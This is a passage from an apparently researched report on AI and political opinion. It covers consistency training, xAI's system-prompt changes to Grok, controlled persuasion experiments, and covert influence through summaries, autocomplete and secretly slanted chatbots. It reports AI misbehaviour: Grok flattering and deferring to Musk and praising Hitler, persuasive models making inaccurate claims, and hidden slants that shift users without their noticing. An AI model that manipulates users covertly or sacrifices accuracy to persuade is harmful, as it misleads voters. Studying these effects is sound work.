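- **Helpfulness consistency:** the judge reads each answer alone and rates it as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

A model that hedges every answer can get a good sentiment score, but its helpfulness score will be lower. Phan and colleagues expect a model that adopts whatever slant a request contains to score well on helpfulness and poorly on sentiment. Their judge might not detect this, because it checks for differences between two answers, as Anthropic's paired test does.

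The helpfulness score is an average. If the three ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that helped fully with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with every request.

#### How the training works

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, in one run with about 500 prompts for each kind of consistency. The process has four steps:

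1. For each sentiment topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, which serve as reference points.
2. Qwen writes its own answers to the training prompts.
3. Gemini places each answer on a sentiment topic between 1 (like the left-leaning reference) and 5 (like the right-leaning one), and also rates its helpfulness. It rates the answers to the other prompts for helpfulness only.
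4. A training program adjusts Qwen to make high-scoring answers more likely.

On sentiment topics, the score that Qwen learns from is

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

The reward for balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. The program multiplies this reward by the one for helpfulness, which stops Qwen from earning a high reward with an evasive answer. Suppose an evasive answer gets 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a useful but slightly slanted one gets 0.7 and 1. Multiplying gives the evasive answer 0.1 and the slanted one 0.7. Adding would give them 1.1 and 1.7, so the evasive answer would earn well over half as much as the slanted one.

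#### Gains and costs

GPT-5.5 graded the results, so the judge was not the one used in training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Qwen improved a great deal, but its lead over much larger models is less meaningful than it seems, because the researchers trained Qwen with the same list of techniques that the judge used to grade it. The other models had no such preparation. Qwen's rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's public test of even-handedness is a better sign of improvement, because that test uses quite different prompts.

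Phan and colleagues say that the training preserves helpfulness, but their main measure is close to what the training rewarded, and their main experiments do not test factual accuracy. The training may also make the model less pluralistic. The reward treats "fence-sitting" as a fault, which makes sense when a user has asked for an argument on one side. If Qwen also avoided fence-sitting on an open question about the minimum wage, it might stop giving the range of reasonable answers that OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models.

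The midpoint also depends on the references Gemini writes. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing reference and an extreme right-wing one, an answer halfway between them would lean right, and training would reward it as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked several models before choosing Gemini. The topics are mainly American, and the training covers only single replies.

The training also changed answers to questions it had not covered. Qwen's choices between policies became more centrist. Before training, its choices between outcomes for different groups had implied a lower value for the lives of non-white people than for those of white people. Afterwards, the implied values were much closer to equal. Most people would welcome that change, but it shows that training on about 1,000 prompts can affect a model's judgments well beyond the subject of those prompts.

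A system prompt was less effective. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

### How far prompts can move a model

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) measured how far prompts alone could move a model's ideology. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art, and compared each model's answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. A model that gave the same answers under both had no "plasticity", whatever its usual politics.

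The first method was a system prompt telling the model to act as a left-wing or right-wing consultant. Most models' answers barely changed, and some shifted in the opposite direction from the one requested. Adding detailed positions on nine topics, including immigration and vaccine mandates, made little difference. The main exceptions were Google's small Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano, whose most likely answers changed considerably.

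Next, the researchers left the system prompt alone and put four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers into the user's message. This caused much larger shifts, especially on economic questions and in larger, newer models. This fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that one sentence about the user's politics can change a model's answers.

The questionnaire caused some odd results. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways. The models may have been responding partly to a familiar type of question rather than to its political content.

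System prompts can still change a chatbot's politics. Many of the models that barely moved were small or old, and the test allowed only one-word answers. The system prompt also had to compete with non-political examples in the user's message. Grok's operator used system prompts on a large model that wrote full replies, and Grok's answers changed within days.

### Grok's changes in 2025

In May 2025, Grok began repeating claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that an employee of Grok's developer, then called xAI, had added the subject to the system prompt without approval. xAI called the change unauthorised and quickly disabled it.

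In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved "significantly". According to PolitiFact, xAI updated the system prompt that weekend, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were complaining of a shift to the right by 8 July.

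Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Before the update, it had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. Afterwards, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, it repeated a version of them. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. The article notes that xAI might also have made unpublished changes, so the published instructions may not fully explain Grok's behaviour.

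Musk launched Grok 4 on 9 July. The researcher Simon Willison found that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* called this more revealing than the antisemitic replies. Willison did not think that xAI had told Grok to do this. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* summarises his explanation that Grok may have inferred that its owner's opinions were relevant. If he was right, a model can start deferring to its owner without being told to.

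xAI changed the prompt again on 11 July, telling Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media. Four days later it restored an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

#### The New York Times reconstruction

xAI's successive prompts made a before-and-after test possible. In an analysis published in September 2025, New York Times reporters used Grok's API to run different versions of the system prompt, and gave each version 41 political questions from a survey by NORC at the University of Chicago.

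By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences*. The Times also tested a business version without these instructions. Its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

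The table shows three individual answers that changed. The last comes from WBUR (2025) and was the overnight fix that Musk promised in July.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Declined to say without "neutral statistics" (16 May prompt) | The left has been associated with more incidents (6 July prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
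| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's |

The reconstruction is stronger evidence than a comparison of Grok with ChatGPT, because the business version shows how Grok answers without the added instructions. But it may not match what users saw at the time, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 during the period and an old prompt may affect a newer model differently. Some of the 41 answers may also have changed by chance.

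Some of Grok's answers moved left, which suggests that xAI had only loose control over the result. An instruction to distrust the media does not specify a position on abortion, and the model's earlier training still influences its answer on that issue. The changes were uneven even within social issues, with Grok's answer about gender moving sharply right.

#### Later incidents

In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said that users had tricked it. *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) notes that many people instead suspected that its training had rewarded flattery, and nobody outside the company could determine which explanation was right.

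The company later promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes screenshots Musk posted in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the answer complex. The screenshots were chosen to advertise Grok, so they are weak evidence of how it answers in general. By the time of Convovo's test, Grok's preference for Republicans seemed to come largely from its web searches.

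### Moving one opinion without moving others

An owner can change a single answer, as Musk did with the question about Western civilisation. A system prompt instruction such as "if asked about X, answer Y" can do this without retraining. Keeping the change from spreading to other topics is harder. When xAI gave Grok a general attitude instead of a specific answer, the instruction affected its answers on economics and gender and its treatment of Jewish people.

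Training can affect a model's answers beyond the subject or language it was trained on. When Phan and colleagues trained Qwen to write about politics more consistently, the value it assigned to different groups' lives changed. In the state-media experiment, training Llama on Chinese news articles also made its answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean more favourable to the Chinese government. Several commercial models were more positive about Russia and North Korea when questioned in Chinese. A developer who wanted to change one opinion through training would have to test many others to find out what else had changed.

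These side effects make some changes easier for outsiders to notice. Changes to Grok were especially visible because it replies publicly on X, xAI published its prompts, and Musk announced several fixes. Even so, people sometimes needed an older version for comparison. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler recognised that Grok 3 was promoting fringe arguments about climate change by comparing it with earlier versions, which had not. Grok produced an explanation when a reporter asked about the shift, but a model's account of its own training is not reliable evidence.

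A small change through post-training would be much harder to detect, especially in private conversations. Suppose a developer raised the share of answers supporting a higher minimum wage from 50% to 60%. An outsider would need about 390 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them through an API would be cheap, but the outsider would have to choose the question and save the old answers before the change. Anyone who monitored 1,000 questions this way would see about 50 apparent shifts by chance, and would have to retest the questions that showed one to find out which shifts were real.

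## Experiments in which AI is told to persuade

To find out whether chatbots can change people's minds, researchers have instructed models to argue for a position and then measured people's opinions.

### How the experiments work

In most of these experiments, participants first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as "The minimum wage should rise". A computer then randomly assigns them either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average, so the difference between their final ratings is the persuasive effect.

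The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with the model and could exchange up to ten. They received their full fee even if they stopped after two, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

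A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it about three points more.

### Model size and post-training

If bigger models were much more persuasive, the companies that can afford to build them would gain most of the influence. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical post-training. Among these, each tenfold increase in the computation used for pre-training added 1.83 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own ways, there was no reliable link with size:

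| Model | Estimated pre-training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |

In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computation to add 3.19 points. They attribute the difference between the two versions to post-training. This inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and the computation figures are estimates made outside the company.

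The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The second was a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points to the open models' average of 7.3.

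For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the persuasiveness of 12 replies follows a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A model whose replies vary a quarter as much will therefore gain a quarter as much, even if the reward model always picks the best reply.

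Selection raised the persuasive effect of a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from about 6 points to 9, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). This put it level with the older GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

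That wording is a little misleading because fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had almost no effect, and the reward model that produced the gains was itself a version of GPT-4o. Anyone running the whole system on a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might choose replies less well.

### Facts and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry about, made AI only slightly more persuasive. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions the participant's age, gender, party and other details. Tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

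The instructions in the prompt mattered more. The researchers compared a basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") with seven specific strategies. The most effective was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Models may be bad at these because people may not believe that a chatbot empathises with them.

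Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

The effect of the facts prompt varies among newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that used the same prompt, with 19,145 participants. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot shifted the share of people who supported the policy. These figures are not comparable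 with points on a 100-point scale, because someone who moves only from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts fully as a new supporter.

| Model | Basic prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error. GPT's loss is better supported, because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with the facts prompt in the first experiment.

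To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the use of ten persuasion strategies in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion. Urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic prompt. But the chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person was already changing their mind. The safest conclusion is that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so, so its effect has to be tested on each model.

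### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims that the models made, using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. However, most of the changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims |
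|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 percentage points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.5 percentage points |
| Imitation training, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 percentage points |

The facts prompt also made the models' claims less accurate. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

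This doesn't mean false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, offers an explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

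The researchers then estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These chatbots made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

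### Conversations about candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have rarely considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change candidate preferences during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted preferences more than researchers usually find with video advertisements.

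Nature published the study in December 2025 and also released the referees' reports, in the *Peer Review File* (2025). The draft they reviewed covered the US election, with more than 2,000 participants, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, with about 500. One referee puts the shifts in the draft at two to three points on a 100-point scale. These are much smaller than the effects on policy issues in Britain, which fits the idea that opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris are hard to change.

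Models that argued for Trump made more inaccurate statements than models that argued for Harris. This happened despite explicit instructions to be truthful, as Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Two campaigns could therefore use the same model with the same prompt and give voters information of different quality. The apparent size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a fact. A referee asked whether a fact-checker can rate the claim that Trump managed the pandemic effectively as true or false, or whether it is a matter of opinion.

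The same referee found the results mildly reassuring because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, while voters' other sources include cable news personalities, social media posts and misinformed relatives.

### Chatbots against advertisements and experts

Campaigns already have ways to persuade people, so AI changes politics only if it is better or cheaper than those. Chen and colleagues' first experiment compared four chatbots with a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

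The chatbots cut support for a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault meant that participants who should have seen an opposing video advertisement got a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate for the advertisement was 5.9 points. The conversations also lasted longer than the video, with a median of seven turns and 614 words. The comparison shows that a conversation persuades more than one short advertisement, but a campaign can show an advertisement many times to people who would never open a chat.

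Claude was the most persuasive of the four companies' models in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. In the second experiment, the chatbots had larger effects when they argued for the more Democratic position. The participant's opinion, not random assignment, determined which side the chatbot argued, so this difference might come from the models, the two issues or the people who held each view.

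Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models from four companies with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

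| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

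#### Speed and length

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead over the coached debaters, the researchers made it write messages of roughly the debaters' length and wait as long as a debater would before sending them. The lead disappeared. The AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less.

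This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from volume, although the test changed speed and length together and so can't show how much each contributed. The experiment banned pasting and prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply, so a real canvasser with a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

Participants were poor judges of the claims' accuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The researchers conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the model.

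### How long the effect lasts

In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In the conversations about US candidates, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

The study of debaters and canvassers has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (usually about ten), the researchers asked participants about the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had an advantage, but of only 1.5 points.

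This weakens Kunievsky's argument that an elite would pay to keep the public divided. In the invented example above, the elite saved about 67 by reducing its majority early. If only 14% of each shift lasted until the next period, it could save at most about 2. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### What a developer can change without choosing a side

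The reward model in the Science study learned which replies moved people towards whatever position the prompt specified, and did not favour the left or the right. The same system could argue for or against a higher minimum wage. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive without making any political decision, and leave the operator who writes the system prompt to choose the side.

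Developers might even make a model more persuasive by accident. There is no sign that OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025. Training that rewards long, detailed, fact-filled answers could have this effect, because those qualities moved opinion in the British experiments.

The companies' bias tests would not catch such a change. A model that had become equally good at arguing for both sides would get the same score on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. To detect the change, a developer would have to run persuasion experiments on people before and after an update, and check the accuracy of the model's claims at the same time.

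The models' existing rules did not prevent persuasion in these experiments either. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots agreed to persuade every participant. In the second, only one chatbot conversation involved a refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

Stricter rules at the large companies would not cover open models that anyone can run. But a small group would lack the data to train the reward model, which needed tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have kept most of their transcripts private, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

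### From a paid conversation to an election

Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer from an online survey platform, and may have been more open to arguing with a chatbot than the average voter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that their results barely changed when they weighted the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education. They also cite research showing that treatments that work well on online volunteers tend to work well on representative samples. They accept that the absolute size of the effects may not hold for the wider population, but have more confidence in the comparisons between methods, such as using facts versus personalising the message.

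Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the candidate experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues respond that such politeness would be unlikely to last ten months. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points remaining by then were genuine, but it leaves open how much of the initial 12.9 points was genuine.

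Getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle. The researchers in both British studies concede that people may not spend nine or 14 minutes on a dense political discussion unless they are paid. The effect on an electorate is roughly the effect on each participant multiplied by the share of people who take part. In Pew's survey, about 3% of US adults were asking chatbots for suggestions about how to vote. If chatbots moved all of them ten points in the same direction, average opinion would shift by 0.3 points, and the shift would shrink to little more than 0.1 points a month later. That could matter in a very close race, and the share of people reached may grow. That share would also be larger if chatbots persuaded people through slanted answers to ordinary questions rather than openly.

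A shift in opinion also may not change a vote. One of Nature's referees noted that a drop from 100 to 98 in someone's support for a candidate would not affect an election, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The published supplement to the candidate study analyses voting likelihood and vote choice, but both are self-reported. In the British debater study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

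The best evidence on whether AI persuasion changes behaviour comes from an experiment on charitable giving. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. About 4.5 months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than changing one's vote, and the researchers cite earlier work in which a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on action.

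Finally, the participants heard from only one side. In a campaign, a voter who talked to one party's chatbot would also see the other party's advertisements and might talk to its chatbot too. If both sides were equally persuasive, their effects might largely cancel out, but voters would be left with inaccurate claims from each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would still have power, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

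## Experiments in which AI influences opinion without being told to

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise news about a strike or finish a sentence doesn't expect an argument, and usually nobody has told the chatbot to make one. Experiments on tasks like these are closer to everyday use than the persuasion experiments. In some, researchers used a model much as its developer had released it, while in others they secretly gave the model a slant. The experiments with a slanted model show what a developer or operator could achieve rather than what chatbots already do.

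### Summaries of historical events

Slant is probably hardest to notice in an accurate summary that offers no opinion. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

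The researchers randomly assigned each person to read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the versions were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

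| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summaries left readers 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia's did, or 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. This was about half the effect of the summaries with deliberate liberal framing.

The result is fragile, however. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers looked at each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample.

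Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. GPT-4o's account left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but a critic could say this was because Wikipedia's was too conservative. Both events were left-wing protests, though GPT-4o also tended to use liberal framing when the researchers had it summarise anti-union protests and race riots. The paper doesn't report whether readers noticed the framing. Each reader saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the two.

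### Suggestions while writing

Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next words as someone types, can influence people while they are putting their views into words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

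Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, led from Cornell University, extended this to public policy in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote short essays about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 and could accept them by pressing tab. The researchers had told the model to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

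People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone cannot explain the shift.

About 30% of the people offered suggestions never accepted one, and their opinions shifted too. This is striking because people who reject suggestions in favour of testing are probably more opposed to testing than average, which should have made this group look further from the AI's position.

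The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how much each person's opinion changed. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the AI's suggestions took a left-wing position on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and a right-wing one on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Opinions shifted towards the AI's position whether it was left-wing or right-wing, while the opinions of people who wrote without AI did not change.

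Few people noticed the assistant's influence. About three-quarters of those who received its suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers don't yet know why the suggestions worked. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily, which would best explain why people who accepted none of the suggestions still changed their opinions. The experiments measured only short-term changes.

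### Chatbots that inform a decision

A voter who asks an AI about a policy normally has a conversation with it rather than reading a single summary. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly assigned whether the person could also chat with an AI model. They didn't tell the model to persuade, but they had chosen it because its answers to survey questions on that topic were extreme.

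The researchers matched models to topics because a model can lean in different directions on different issues. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. If they had used only its average position, they would have expected the wrong shift on gun control.

People with a chat box were 5 percentage points more likely than people without one to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. It was no weaker among people who followed politics closely or knew chatbots well. The effect was larger among people who asked more questions, but they chose how many to ask, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

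People with a chat box also had to spend at least three minutes on the question, while those without one typically spent 16 seconds. The extra thought alone might change some answers, but it would not obviously push people towards the model's side, especially when models leaned in opposite directions on different topics.

Respondents never saw the model's own answer to the policy question. Two-thirds of their messages asked for information and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's position. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that whoever supplies a popular model could influence its users without their noticing. That is plausible, but they inferred it from how people used the chatbot. Asking respondents what they had noticed would be a firmer test.

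#### A hidden slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a study led from the University of Washington, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden instructions to each message, much as an operator could with a system prompt.

Participants did two tasks, in random order. In one, they talked with a chatbot about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was. Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards supporting the conservative topic, compared with Democrats who used the neutral version. Republicans who used the liberal version moved the other way.

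In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The largest changes occurred when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
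| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (not significant) |

These are average changes in percentage points of the budget. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion in this task, so much of its influence was open, even though its instructions were hidden. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) adds that the biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by reframing topics.

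Participants who recognised the bias changed their opinions just as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less, but the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge or awareness, so other differences between these people might explain both results.

The comparison with a neutral chatbot may understate the total effect. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. A model can apparently change opinions even when it refuses to take a stance, as the neutral version did on 76% of Political Compass questions.

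#### When influence might be welcome

A change of opinion is not necessarily harmful, since a voter may have learned something relevant. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose in *DeliberationBench* that a chatbot's influence be judged against deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same survey again.

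The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policies from earlier deliberative polls with a model that had not been told to persuade them, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, while the travel conversations did not.

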